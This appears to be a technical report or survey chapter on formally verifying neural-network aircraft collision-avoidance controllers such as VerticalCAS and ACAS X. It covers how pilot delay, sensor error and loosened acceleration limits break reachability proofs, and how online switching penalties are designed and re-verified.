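The VerticalCAS optimisation assigns a probability of 0.25 each second to the pilot's weakest permitted acceleration. Ten consecutive seconds at that acceleration have a probability of about one in a million, so they barely affect the scores. The reachability analysis doesn't weight sequences by probability, so this one counts as much as any other ten-second sequence.

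A proof needs a firm limit on every disturbance. If pilot errors followed a bell curve, which puts no limit on their size, a near mid-air collision (NMAC) would always be reachable with some tiny probability. The analyst has to choose a maximum error, and the proof does not cover a pilot who exceeds it.

For the underpowered car from the earlier paper, Julian and Kochenderfer added a disturbance to the engine command, which is −1, 0 or 1, and simulated 10,000 cars at each disturbance level. When the disturbance was random, its size didn't affect the slowest car's time to leave the valley. When it always opposed the engine, every car got out if the disturbance was below 0.5, but reachability analysis could prove this only up to 0.25. The disturbance level at which a proof fails is thus a cautious estimate of the level at which the controller fails, and here the two may differ by a factor of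 two.

### Looser accelerations in VerticalCAS

For VerticalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer widened every acceleration limit by the same amount δ. With δ = 2, for example, a pilot given an ordinary climb advisory may accelerate at 10.2 to 14.2 feet per second squared, and a pilot who is clear of conflict may accelerate at up to 5 in either direction.

| δ (ft/s²) | Ordinary advisories (ft/s²) | Clear of conflict (ft/s²) | Smallest vertical separation when the countdown reaches zero (ft) | At the fixed point (ft) | Proof |
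|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.2 | ±3 | 390 | 530 | succeeds |
| 1 | 11.2 to 13.2 | ±4 | 375 | 530 | succeeds |
| 2 | 10.2 to 14.2 | ±5 | 215 | 510 | succeeds |
| 3 | 9.2 to 15.2 | ±6 | 200 | 510 | succeeds |
| 4 | 8.2 to 16.2 | ±7 | 113 | 420 | succeeds |
| 5 | 7.2 to 17.2 | ±8 | 101 | 420 | succeeds |
| 6 | 6.2 to 18.2 | ±9 | 12 | none | fails |

At δ = 5 the proof succeeds by one foot. The result is still better than it looks, because from δ = 4 onwards the proof covers the whole range of accelerations that the optimisation assumed for ordinary climb and descend advisories, about 8.3 to 16.2. It also covers the range for the strengthened advisories. It does not cover the range for clear of conflict, for which the optimisation allowed 10.7 in either direction. Matching that would require δ = 7.7, and the proof fails at δ = 6.

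The sweep loosens all the limits together, so it doesn't show which of them breaks the proof. Slower responses to the advisories explain only part of the lost separation. A pilot who has to go from the fastest climb in the analysis, 2,500 feet per minute, to a descent at the same rate loses about 155 feet by accelerating at 8.4 instead of 13.4 ft/s², but the proven separation fell by 289 feet between δ = 0 and δ = 5. The rest may come from pilots who build up speed towards the intruder while they are clear of conflict, or from the larger regions that wider limits produce. Julian and Kochenderfer note that the failure at δ = 6 could be an approximation error.

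In one case from a benchmark version of VerticalCAS, the pilot's choice of acceleration decides whether the ownship stays safe. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes encounters that begin with the intruder 129 to 133 feet below the ownship, which must stay more than 100 feet away vertically for ten seconds. When the ownship is descending at 22.5 feet per second, two tools, CORA and CROWN-Reach, prove it safe if the pilot always picks the middle permitted acceleration. If the pilot always picks the one that brings the aircraft closest together, both tools find a flight that breaks the limit.

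If the network advises a climb from the first second, a pilot who starts 129 feet above the intruder and accelerates upwards at 9.4 feet per second squared gets no closer than 103 feet. At 8.05 feet per second squared, the smallest distance is 98 feet. The two accelerations differ by a little more than one step of δ in the table above. However, neither flight ends in an NMAC, because the ten seconds are over at least 15 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

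### Turning and faster intruders

HorizontalCAS tolerates much less weakening. Under the nominal assumptions, the aircraft provably stay at least 1,046 feet apart, but Julian and Kochenderfer found that loosening the turn limits slightly makes an NMAC reachable. After they retrained the networks to alert earlier, the proof held with limits 0.2 degrees per second wider. The optimisation, by comparison, lets the intruder turn at up to 1 degree per second.

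An intruder that turns at just 0.2 degrees per second while flying at 185 feet per second ends up about 2,050 feet to the side of its original path after 80 seconds. The ownship's turns also become uncertain, and they rotate the frame in which the analysis measures positions. For an intruder 10,000 feet away, an uncertainty of 0.2 degrees per second shifts the computed position by another 35 feet each second.

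The proof also failed when both aircraft flew at the same speed, which Julian and Kochenderfer attributed to approximation errors. These errors probably build up because an intruder flying alongside at the same speed and heading doesn't move relative to the ownship. Its cell leads back to itself every second, and rounding can add neighbouring cells each time, so the computed set spreads towards the ownship. An intruder flying 15 feet per second slower falls behind instead.

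They add a more general argument, which applies once the intruder can steer. Reachability analysis has to cover every permitted manoeuvre, including those of an intruder that chases the ownship on purpose. Suppose the intruder always points straight at the ownship. Let *d* be the distance between them and φ the angle between the ownship's heading and the direction that leads directly away from the intruder. The distance changes at the rate:

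$$\dot d = v_{\text{own}}\cos\varphi - v_{\text{int}}$$

When the ownship flies at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185, the ownship gains distance as long as its heading is within 22 degrees of directly away from the intruder. At equal speeds it can at best hold its distance, and it loses some with every turn. A faster intruder that can match its turns will catch it whatever the controller advises. Julian and Kochenderfer conclude that their method cannot guarantee safety against an intruder with at least as much control authority as the ownship. A failed proof against such an intruder is therefore not evidence of a fault in the network.

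Some failures against fast intruders are caused by the networks, though. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined an older, larger set of 45 networks for ownship speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second and intruder speeds up to 1,200. They found collisions even though their intruder never turns, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows advisories immediately. In one case, the ownship is already moving out of the path of an intruder approaching from behind, and the networks turn it back into that path. The intruder is not chasing the ownship, and the collision would not have happened without the system.

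### How close an intruder may first appear

In practice a system may have to ignore an intruder for a while, for instance because the ownship is avoiding a second one. The run in which Julian and Kochenderfer left a circle out of the starting list shows how long it could wait. With the ownship at the origin and flying along the *x* axis at speed *v*, the list keeps only the positions that satisfy:

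$$(x - vt)^2 + y^2 > (vt + d)^2$$

After *t* seconds of straight flight, the ownship is at the point (*vt*, 0). An intruder flying at the same speed also covers *vt*, so it can be within *d* of the ownship only if it started within *vt* + *d* of that point. The circle removes exactly these intruders. It reaches far ahead of the ownship's starting point but only *d* behind it.

With *d* set to 2,000 feet, the proof succeeded for 24 seconds and failed for 20. At the combined speed, a head-on intruder is about 30 seconds away at the edge of the larger circle and about 26 seconds away at the edge of the smaller one. The system can therefore wait until an intruder reaches the larger circle, and the point at which waiting can no longer be proved safe lies somewhere between the two.

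These figures hold only for the two fixed speeds. In another of Bak and Tran's collisions, the networks command a turn as soon as the intruder comes within their 60,760-foot range, but the slow ownship still cannot avoid it.

### A pilot who follows old advice

All the proofs so far assume that the pilot responds immediately. To model a delay of up to ε seconds, Julian and Kochenderfer let the pilot follow any advisory from the previous ε seconds. The analysis then has to remember more. Each entry in the list pairs a cell with the last ε advisories, *p*<sub>1</sub> being the most recent, so a three-second delay in VerticalCAS gives 729 possible histories per cell instead of nine. If *a* is the new advisory and *b* the one the pilot follows, the update from the nominal analysis becomes:

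$$R(t+1) = \{(c',(a,p_1,\dots,p_{\varepsilon-1})) : (c,(p_1,\dots,p_\varepsilon))\in R(t),\ a\in A(c,p_1),\ b\in\{a,p_1,\dots,p_\varepsilon\},\ c'\cap N(c,b)\neq\emptyset\}\ \cup\ B$$

With a three-second pilot delay and the nominal accelerations, the list contains many NMAC cells when the countdown reaches zero. The same networks keep the aircraft at least 390 feet apart when the pilot obeys immediately.

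In one example of the failure, the ownship is flying level, 50 feet below the intruder, when the network changes its advice from climb to descend. The pilot is still following the climb advice and accelerates upwards at 12.2 feet per second squared. In three seconds the ownship rises ½ × 12.2 × 3² = 55 feet. It is now 5 feet above the intruder and climbing at 36.6 feet per second, so the network changes its advice back to climb.

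The ownship exceeds the advised climb rate of 25 feet per second because, under the rules in JuliaReach's *Vertical Collision Avoidance System (VerticalCAS)*, the model checks only once a second whether the pilot has reached that rate. After two seconds the ownship is climbing at 24.4 feet per second, so the pilot accelerates for another second.

The pilot then starts to follow the descend advisory and spends three seconds cancelling the climb. Six seconds after the first change of advice, the ownship is flying level again, 60 feet above the intruder. The vertical distance has been below 100 feet the whole time, so an NMAC occurs if the countdown reaches zero during this period.

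Each of the network's decisions was reasonable given how it was trained. The optimisation assumed that the pilot responds within a second, in which case continuing to climb is the quickest way out of danger. It penalised reversals but, because of the assumed response time, did not account for one arriving just as the pilot began to act on the previous advisory.

With enough time left, one such episode would do no harm, because the descend advisories become too old to follow and three more seconds of climbing take the ownship 115 feet above the intruder. The danger comes from repeated episodes. The table below shows a simplified controller that advises a climb whenever the ownship is above the intruder and a descent whenever it is below. Each second, the pilot follows either the new advisory or one from the last three seconds.

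| Second | Height above the intruder (ft) | Vertical rate (ft/s) | New advisory | Advisory the pilot follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | +12.2 | climb | descend |
| 1 | 9.1 | 0 | climb | descend |
| 2 | 3.0 | −12.2 | climb | climb |
| 3 | −3.1 | 0 | descend | climb |
| 4 | 3.0 | +12.2 | climb | descend |

The aircraft are in the same state at second 4 as at second 0, so the loop can continue until they lose horizontal separation. Julian and Kochenderfer describe the same kind of endless cycle in their earlier paper, where the proof also failed with a three-second delay, smaller networks and different acceleration limits. In both papers, a penalty that prevents a second reversal makes the NMACs unreachable.

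The pilot in this model is less helpful than an ordinary slow pilot because it can go back and forth between old and new advisories. A pilot with a steady three-second lag, as in the trace, acts on every advisory in order and gets away. The failure therefore doesn't show that an ordinary slow pilot would stay around the intruder's altitude for 40 seconds. But even the steady pilot in the trace spends more than eight seconds within 100 feet of that altitude.

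### Errors in the measured position

Repeated reversals also appear when the pilot is prompt but the sensors are inaccurate. For HorizontalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer allowed an error of up to 5% of the distance to the intruder. The aircraft are in cell *c*, but the network may receive any position in a larger box around it, so the verifier has to find every advisory the network could give for positions in that box. For an intruder 10,000 feet away, the box extends 500 feet beyond the cell on every side.

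Larger boxes take the verifier longer, and the queries took about a hundred times as much computing time as before, which would be more than 20,000 CPU-hours, up from 227. The proof then failed because in many cells the network could advise either a strong left or a strong right turn.

This was true whatever the previous advisory had been. HorizontalCAS has a separate network for each previous advisory so that it can continue a turn once it has begun. In these cells, a measurement error could make the network for "strong left" advise a strong right turn, and a second error could make the network for "strong right" advise a strong left turn again. The ownship might then alternate between the two and fly roughly straight into the intruder. Julian and Kochenderfer suggest penalising reversals more heavily here as well, but they did not test this.

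### Telling repeated switching from large cells

The approximation alone could produce such a loop. Manganaris and colleagues note that early methods for closed-loop analysis often had large approximation errors. A cell that permits both climb and descend doesn't prove a fault either, because any network that gives both advisories has a boundary between them, and that boundary has to pass through some cell, however small the cells are.

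Repeated switching requires the network to change its mind in both directions. Imagine a network that goes from climb to descend only when the intruder is more than 40 feet above, and from descend to climb only when it is more than 40 feet below. This gap of 80 feet is meant to keep the advice steady. An analysis can still find a loop for one of three reasons:

- **Cell size.** A cell that covers altitude differences from −50 to 50 feet contains both switching points, so the analysis lets the network switch back and forth while the aircraft stay in that cell. With cells of 20 feet, no cell contains both points.
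- **Delay.** In the trace above, the ownship moves from 50 feet below the intruder to 60 feet above it while the pilot catches up. It really does pass both switching points.
- **Sensor error.** If the measured altitude can be wrong by 50 feet, an intruder at exactly the same altitude can appear on the far side of either point. Smaller cells make no difference to this.

Repeating the analysis with smaller cells is a good first check. If the loop remains, the analyst can set the delay or the sensor error to zero and see whether that removes it.

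The more decisive check is to find a concrete flight and replay it. Bak and Tran turned this into a systematic procedure. They first change the controller slightly, by rounding the state to the centre of its cell before it enters the network. Each network then gives exactly one advisory per cell, and running it once reveals which. The procedure works backwards from there:

1. Take all the positions in which the aircraft have collided, and divide them into small sets.
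2. For each set, compute exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and keep only the states in which the rounded controller would have given the advisory that leads to the collision.
3. Repeat this until no states are left, or until the chain reaches a state in which the intruder is still out of range.
4. In the second case, pick a starting point from that state and simulate the flight with the original network, without rounding. If the aircraft collide, the failure is real. If they do not, halve one of the cell dimensions and start again.

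Bak and Tran show that this procedure either finds a real collision or proves the rounded controller safe. The proof does not apply to the original network, so an operator relying on it would have to fly the rounded controller.

For the full range of speeds, the procedure usually found a real collision in under a minute, with cells as large as 500 feet. With the speeds fixed at the HorizontalCAS values, it proved the rounded controller safe in 61 seconds. Random simulation was much less effective at finding collisions. In encounters where the aircraft start at different altitudes, it found an average of 0.07 collisions per 1.5 million simulations.

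In one of the real collisions, the networks switch from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before impact, just as the intruder passes directly behind the ownship and the bearing input jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause. If they are right, the better remedy would be to give the networks an input that doesn't jump.

Julian and Kochenderfer do not report a replay of this kind for the delay or the sensor error. The penalty's success doesn't show that the failures were real, because blocking reversals removes artificial loops as well as real ones. The delay failure is probably real, since it appeared with two sets of networks on two different grids and simple arithmetic reproduces the mechanism. The evidence for the sensor error failure is weaker. Measurement error makes reversals possible regardless of cell size,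 but whether a string of them leads to an NMAC depends on the looser motion bounds of HorizontalCAS.

Even a real failure may require a very unlikely series of errors. The thesis *Safe and efficient aircraft guidance and control using neural networks* describes a search for the most likely sequence of small input disturbances that makes a controller fail. An engineer can then judge whether sensors could plausibly produce that sequence.

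### State uncertainty in work from 2025 and 2026

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, treat the measurement error as an opponent. Their method computes a safety margin *V*(*x*, *t*) for every state *x* and time *t*. This is the smallest distance to failure that the system will have before the final time *T* if the errors are always as harmful as possible. Let *ℓ*(*x*) be the present distance to failure, π the controller, *e* the error in the state it receives, *d* any outside disturbance and *f* the motion. The margin satisfies:

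$$\min\Big\{\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \min_{d,e}\,\nabla V\cdot f\big(x,\pi(x+e),d\big),\ \ \ell(x)-V\Big\} = 0, \qquad V(x,T)=\ell(x)$$

The computation starts at the final time, when the margin is the current distance, and works backwards on a grid. At each state it selects the error that shrinks the margin fastest. Any state with a positive margin at the initial time is safe. For a simple controller, the computation can find the worst error exactly, so a failed check also gives a sequence of errors that makes the controller fail. For a neural controller, Lin and colleagues use α,β-CROWN to bound the commands it could give, so the check may again fail even when the controller is safe.

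One test of the method uses an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline for 20 seconds. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images. The proof succeeds with error limits that cover 99.68% of the network's errors on a test set. If the limits cover 99.7%, the aircraft can leave the runway, although other settings of the same controller remain safe.

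Even with a coverage of 99.68%, about 6% of 20-second runs would include an error outside the limits if the aircraft took one image a second and the errors were independent. The proof would not apply to those runs, although the aircraft might well stay on the runway.

In a second test, with a rover navigating around obstacles, Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs from each grid point with random errors. The simulations missed many of the unsafe states that the method found. They also compared the method with NNV on a similar task. The regions that NNV could not prove safe were 1.9 times as large as the method's for a horizon of half a second and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds.

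For collision avoidance, the method would reduce the approximation errors that make the HorizontalCAS failures hard to interpret. It still needs a grid, which limits the number of state variables. The controllers in these tests also output a continuous turn rate and have no memory of their last command. An analysis of repeated reversals would have to add the previous advisories to the state, as Julian and Kochenderfer did.

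The way a controller is trained also affects how hard it is to verify. Sasaki and colleagues compare two controllers that drive a robot around an obstacle, one trained on single states and the other on sets of states that represent uncertainty about the robot's position. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds for the second, while JuliaReach could verify only the second. In this benchmark, however, only the starting position is uncertain, and the controller always receives the robot's true state.

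## Designing an online penalty on switching

ACAS X had trouble with repeated reversals years before Julian and Kochenderfer found them in VerticalCAS. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes fifteen months of tuning the airliner version. At the start, the system issued nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS in simulations of recorded encounters. In one encounter it issued ten reversals in 21 seconds, each contradicting the previous instruction, and did not resolve the conflict. The developers raised the penalty on a reversal and put an infinite penalty on any further reversal in the same encounter.

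The optimisation can easily include a higher penalty for reversing, but a ban on further reversals is harder to add because it depends on whether the system has already reversed, and the score table has no variable for that.

### Costs that need memory

An *offline cost* is included in the optimisation, before the controller is in use. An *online penalty* is a cost that the software adds to the controller's scores while it runs. The aviation literature calls this an online cost. A *switching penalty* is an online penalty on changing the current decision.

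In *Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2013) explain why ACAS X needs both offline and online costs. An offline cost can depend only on the current state and the advisory. The state includes the previous advisory but not how long ago it was issued, so the optimisation cannot penalise a reversal after 4 seconds more heavily than one after 30 seconds.

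Adding the age to the state would make the table much larger. The table in Asmar and Kochenderfer's report covers 31 relative altitudes, 25 vertical rates for each aircraft, 41 countdown values and 19 advisory states, which makes about 15 million combinations. Ages from 0 to 10 seconds would raise that to 166 million, and recording whether the system has already reversed would double it. An offline penalty that needs no new variable leaves the table the same size. Asmar and Kochenderfer therefore keep the penalties that need memory out of the table and apply them in flight.

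Asmar (2013), in *Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments*, sets out the resulting decision loop. The software estimates the state, looks up the table cost of each advisory, works out the online penalties, and selects the advisory with the lowest sum:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \big[\,J(s,a) + P(m,s,a)\,\big]$$

Here *J* is the table cost of advisory *a* in state *s*, and *P* is the online penalty. A cost is a score with its sign reversed, so the lowest cost is the highest score. The *memory state* *m* holds the past information needed to compute the penalty, such as the last advisory, its age and the number of reversals so far. The software updates *m* after every decision. The penalty also depends on *s*, because some penalties apply only at certain altitudes.

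A network that reproduces the table's scores can replace the table in this formula if the penalty is on the same scale as the scores. A designer can then change how readily the controller switches without retraining it.

### The penalties in ACAS X

Some of the penalties apply when both aircraft carry a collision avoidance system. Each system sends the other a message saying which direction to avoid, such as "do not climb" if it has selected a climb itself. When both select the same direction at once, the aircraft with the lower transponder address has priority and the other must reverse.

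The table gives the main values from Asmar and Kochenderfer's report, where an NMAC costs 1.

| What the penalty applies to | When | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Within 10 s of issuing an advisory | 0.05 |
| Return to clear of conflict | Within 10 s of issuing an advisory | 0.05 |
| Any other change of advisory | Within 10 s of issuing an advisory | 0.025 |
| Restart (a new advisory after clear of conflict) | Within 10 s of ending the last advisory | 0.05 |
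| Any advisory | First 3 s of tracking an intruder | Infinite |
| Any advisory | Close to the ground | Infinite |
| Change from a climb or descent to "do not climb" or "do not descend" | Intruder within 200 ft vertically | Infinite |
| Reversal or return to clear of conflict, for the aircraft with priority | Intruder within 200 ft vertically, and within 10 s of a conflicting message from it | Infinite |
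| Advisory that conflicts with the intruder's message, for the aircraft without priority | Always | Infinite |

The three-second ban at the start gives the tracking software time to settle on a stable estimate of the intruder's motion.

An NMAC carries a penalty of 1, so an online penalty of 0.05 weighs as much as a 5% chance of an NMAC. The offline penalty for a reversal is only 0.008. With both penalties, a reversal during the first ten seconds has to lower the risk of an NMAC by about 5.8 percentage points to be worthwhile, compared with 0.8 points afterward.

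The online penalties also change which switches are penalized most. Offline, strengthening an advisory carries a penalty of 0.009, slightly more than reversing it. With the online penalties, strengthening within ten seconds carries a penalty of 0.034 and reversing carries one of 0.058.

An online cost can also be negative. Suppose the system has already issued an advisory because of one intruder when a second, more distant one appears. The offline cost of 0.0025 for starting an alert no longer applies, so the system may start manoeuvring against the second aircraft too early. Asmar and Kochenderfer correct this by giving clear of conflict a reward of 0.0025 with respect to that aircraft, equal to the missing cost.

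All these numbers come from a system in development. Asmar's thesis keeps the switching penalties but sets the penalty for an NMAC at 0.65, so the same 0.05 switching penalty is equivalent to a 7.7% chance of an NMAC. *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) Overview* (Castle, 2014), a set of FAA slides, lists an offline reversal cost of 0.01. EUROCAE, the European body for avionics standards, sells the finished algorithms in a separate volume of the standard, and the values there may differ again.

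### Discouraging a switch or forbidding it

The costs in this example are invented. The ownship received a climb advisory four seconds ago. The table assigns a cost of 0.120 to continuing the climb and 0.085 to reversing to a descent. Without a penalty, the system would reverse. The switching penalty raises the cost of reversing to 0.135, so the system keeps the climb advisory.

| Case | Continue climbing | Reverse, table cost | Reverse, with penalty | Result |
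|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s after the advisory | 0.120 | 0.085 | 0.135 | Climb |
| 4 s after the advisory, climb looks worse | 0.200 | 0.085 | 0.135 | Reverse |
| 11 s after the advisory | 0.120 | 0.085 | 0.085 | Reverse |
| Infinite penalty, climb looks worse | 0.200 | 0.085 | ∞ | Climb |

Only an infinite penalty forbids switching. A finite one discourages it, but the system still reverses if the table rates the climb far enough below the alternative, or if the climb is still rated lower when the ten seconds are up.

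A finite penalty is attractive for everyday operation because it suppresses marginal reversals and lets urgent ones through. It is less useful for a safety proof, because if the cost difference exceeds 0.05 anywhere in a listed cell, however rarely, the reachability analysis has to treat the reversal as possible there. A designer who relies on a finite penalty must therefore show that the remaining reversals are harmless.

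An infinite penalty on switching is a simple rule, but it forbids a switch even when the switch is needed. If continuing to climb had a cost of 0.9, meaning a near mid-air collision was almost certain, the system would still keep climbing. Several infinite penalties can also combine to forbid every advisory. Asmar and Kochenderfer break ties between equally good advisories by a fixed order. If every advisory had infinite cost, choosing by such an order would ignore safety, so the designer has to decide beforehand which prohibition to drop.

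A weakness of both kinds of penalty is that the optimisation doesn't anticipate them. Suppose that one climb advisory in ten turns out badly and leads to the first case in the table above. The optimisation evaluates the original climb as though the system would then reverse, at a cost of 0.085. With the penalty, the system instead continues, at a cost of at least 0.120. This adds at least 0.1 × 0.035 = 0.0035 to the true cost of the original climb, which is more than the 0.0025 that the optimisation assigns to starting an alert. The system may therefore commit to a direction a little too readily. Asmar and Kochenderfer acknowledged the same inaccuracy for the restrictions from the other aircraft's messages, but did not expect it to impair performance much.

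An analysis of the table alone does not cover the system that flies. Jeannin and colleagues left out the online penalties when they compared ACAS X with their provably safe regions, so a penalty could replace an advisory they had found safe with one they had not found safe.

### Hysteresis

ACAS X stops issuing advisories close to the ground. Suppose the cutoff were exactly 1,000 feet, and an aircraft flew level at about that height while its altitude readings varied between 980 and 1,020 feet. Advisories would appear and vanish from one second to the next, a fault known as chatter.

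ACAS X has two thresholds instead. An aircraft coming from above can receive advisories until it drops below 900 feet. An aircraft coming from below can receive none until it rises above 1,100 feet. At 1,000 feet, an aircraft can therefore receive advisories only if it came from above. Engineers call this dependence on the past *hysteresis*, and it requires storing only one yes-or-no value. Descend advisories have higher thresholds of 1,000 and 1,200 feet for a descent at 1,500 feet per minute, and 1,450 and 1,650 feet for a descent at 2,500 feet per minute.

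A finite switching penalty produces hysteresis in the costs. Let *D* be the table cost of climbing minus the table cost of descending. Without a penalty, the system changes its advice whenever *D* changes sign. With a penalty of 0.05, it switches from climb to descend only when *D* rises above 0.05, and returns to climb only when *D* falls below −0.05. Sensor noise that moves *D* by 0.03 to either side of zero no longer changes the advice.

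This gap protects much less against a slow pilot. In the VerticalCAS failure, the difference in cost can cross the whole gap while the pilot is still responding to the advice, and the system then reverses its advice despite the penalty.

### What counts as a switch

A change from "climb" to "descend" is clearly a reversal, but ACAS X also issues advisories such as "do not descend", which Asmar and Kochenderfer count as upward. "Descend" is therefore a reversal after "do not descend" and a strengthening after "do not climb".

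A system can avoid a penalty on reversals by passing through clear of conflict. If it goes from climb to clear of conflict and then to descend, neither step is a reversal, but the pilot still receives the same contradictory advice a few seconds later. The ACAS X penalties on returning to clear of conflict and on restarting discourage this sequence. To forbid reversals altogether, the system has to store the last direction it advised through any period without an advisory.

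There is good reason to penalize strengthening less. Holland and colleagues tuned ACAS X to start with the least disruptive safe advisory and strengthen it if the aircraft kept getting closer. A heavy penalty on strengthening would interfere with this or push the system towards stronger advisories from the start. Strengthening also leaves the direction unchanged, so a pilot still following the old advisory is moving in the right direction.

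### Size and duration

The penalty has to exceed the cost differences that noise produces, and it should stay below those that appear when the current advisory is wrong. If these two ranges overlap, no single value meets both conditions, and the designer has to accept some needless reversals or lose some useful ones.

ACAS X's developers found their values by trial. Castle describes a cycle in which computing a table took five minutes and simulating it took twenty. Trying a new online penalty doesn't require recomputing the table, but that saves only the five minutes. The time saved is much greater for a neural network, because changing the offline costs means computing a new table, training new networks and, for VerticalCAS, repeating more than 50 million verifier queries.

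The pilot's response time is a natural guide to how long the penalty should last. Asmar and Kochenderfer model a pilot who reacts to a first advisory after five seconds, with an acceleration of a quarter of gravity. Reaching a climb of 1,500 feet per minute from level flight takes another three seconds, for a total of about eight. After a reversal, the modelled pilot reacts in three seconds and accelerates at a third of gravity. Going from a climb of 1,500 feet per minute to a descent at the same speed takes almost five more seconds, so the total is again about eight. The ten-second penalty therefore lasts slightly longer than either manoeuvre. A much shorter penalty would expire before the aircraft's motion showed whether the advice was working, and a longer one would hamper the response to an intruder that changes course.

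### Timer or counter

A timer penalizes switching for a period after each advisory, whereas a counter limits how often the system may switch in one encounter. With a timer, an infinite penalty bans switching until the timer expires, but it still allows repeated reversals. If each ban lasts ten seconds, the system can reverse 10, 20 and 30 seconds after its first advisory, all within the 40-second countdown of VerticalCAS. If the aircraft remain one above the other after the countdown ends, the timer doesn't limit the number of reversals.

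A counter sets a firm limit on reversals, and pilots already know such a limit from TCAS. Holland and colleagues note that TCAS allows one reversal on geometric grounds, when the current advisory is no longer expected to provide enough separation. Julian and Kochenderfer adopted the same limit for VerticalCAS in their earlier paper and added a count of reversals to the reachability analysis. The count needs only two values, zero and one, whereas a ten-second timer needs eleven. This matters because the analysis must keep a separate list entry for each combination of cell and memory state.

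The drawback of a counter is that the system can waste its one reversal. If a poor altitude estimate causes a needless reversal in the fifth second, none is left when the intruder starts to descend in the twenty-fifth. Holland and colleagues reduced this danger by increasing the penalty on the first reversal as well as forbidding the rest. The counter also has to reset at some point, but resetting it at every clear of conflict would reopen the loophole described above.

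### Conditions on distance and behaviour

Some reversals are necessary. According to the article *TCAS RA Reversal*, accident and incident investigations have shown that pilots sometimes act against an advisory. TCAS may then have to call "Climb, climb NOW" seconds after "Descend, descend". When Holland and colleagues reviewed simulated encounters, they accepted a reversal only if the intruder had manoeuvred after the first advisory and created an unsafe vertical chase. Otherwise, they concluded that the system should have chosen a better first advisory.

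A penalty can include conditions that make such distinctions. EUROCONTROL's *SIR Final Report* (2004) describes a two-part change to the TCAS rules for reversing an advisory. The change lets TCAS reverse earlier when it detects that one of two equipped aircraft is manoeuvring against its advisory, but prevents a reversal that is likely to make the aircraft cross in altitude twice. The second part addresses the same kind of movement as in the VerticalCAS loop.

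The 200-foot condition in ACAS X deals with a delay in the tracking software. In one simulated encounter, the intruder had begun to follow its own advisory, but the tracker had not yet registered the change. The aircraft with priority reversed, then reversed back, and the two passed 35 feet apart vertically. When reversals were forbidden in this situation, they passed 385 feet apart. The ban gives the tracker time to detect the manoeuvre. It is based on the expectation that the intruder will comply, and if the intruder does not, the ban delays a reversal that the ownship needs.

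### What happens when the penalty blocks a switch

ACAS X replaces a blocked advisory with the one that has the next-lowest sum. In the encounter just described, this was a stronger version of the advisory already in force, as the situation required.

The advisory with the next-lowest sum can also be clear of conflict. Suppose the ownship lacks priority and has issued a climb advisory when a message from the other aircraft rules out climbing. The ownship should now reverse to a descent. However, the optimisation does not account for the prohibition, so the table may give clear of conflict a lower cost than a descent. The switching penalty can add to the cost of reversing, and the system would then withdraw its advice in the middle of a conflict. Asmar and Kochenderfer prevent this with another infinite penalty, which forbids clear of conflict for the one decision after such a message.

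Under Julian and Kochenderfer's simpler rule for VerticalCAS, the system continues the previous advisory when the network would issue a second reversal. This prevents an unexpected return to clear of conflict, but it can miss a better option. Suppose the previous advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute and the penalty forbids a descent. Climbing at 1,500 has a cost of 0.200, and climbing at 2,500 has a cost of 0.150. The ACAS X rule strengthens the climb to 2,500, while the simpler rule leaves it at 1,500.

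The simpler rule is much easier to verify. If an advisory already found for a cell would be a second reversal, the analysis can replace it with the previous advisory without a new query. Under the ACAS X rule, the analyst would also need to know which advisory could rank highest after the forbidden ones are removed, which the existing queries do not determine.

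## Proving safety again with the penalty in place

Under Julian and Kochenderfer's single-reversal rule, the system continues the previous advisory when the network advises a second reversal. The proofs for the unmodified networks do not cover a system with this rule. Suppose the last advisory was a climb, and in some cell the network always advises a descent. The earlier analysis computed only the states reached by descending from that cell. If the system has already used its reversal, the rule keeps the climb, and the ownship flies into states that the analysis did not include.

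The old list needs to include the climb and also record whether the system has used its reversal. Each entry in the old list holds a cell and the recent advisories, which may not show whether the system reversed twenty seconds ago. Without that record, the analysis would have to allow both the climb and the descent wherever the network might reverse. This would be sound, because it would include everything the system can do, but it would also allow a third and a fourth reversal, bringing back the loop that broke the proof.

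### Adding memory to the state

Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, give a formal model for controllers that choose among several networks according to the last command. They define the state of the closed loop as the physical state together with the command in force, and their reachable sets are lists of boxes, each paired with one command. The command can be stored exactly because it has only a few values, and a reversal count can be stored exactly for the same reason.

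In their model, a post-processing step computes the command from the network's scores alone. The reversal rule is also a post-processing step, but it depends on the last advisory and the count as well, so the state must include both.

The analysis of the slow pilot already stores the last three advisories, *p*<sub>1</sub> being the most recent. The rule adds a count *k*, which is 0 until the system reverses and 1 afterwards. Let *a* be the advisory the network proposes, and let *r*(*p*<sub>1</sub>, *a*) be 1 if going from *p*<sub>1</sub> to *a* is a reversal and 0 if it is not. The advisory the system issues, *â*, and the new count *k′* are:

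$$\hat a = \begin{cases} p_1 & \text{if } k=1 \text{ and } r(p_1,a)=1 \\ a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad k' = k + r(p_1,\hat a)$$

With a delay of up to ε seconds, the update of the list becomes:

$$R(t+1) = \{(c',(\hat a,p_1,\dots,p_{\varepsilon-1}),k') : (c,(p_1,\dots,p_\varepsilon),k)\in R(t),\ a\in A(c,p_1),\ b\in\{\hat a,p_1,\dots,p_\varepsilon\},\ c'\cap N(c,b)\neq\emptyset\}\ \cup\ B$$

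The argument for a one-second step is then the same as before. If an entry matches the aircraft's position, the advisories the pilot has received and the count in the software, then an entry on the next list will match all three a second later. The cells in *B*, where a new intruder may appear, also need a history and a count.

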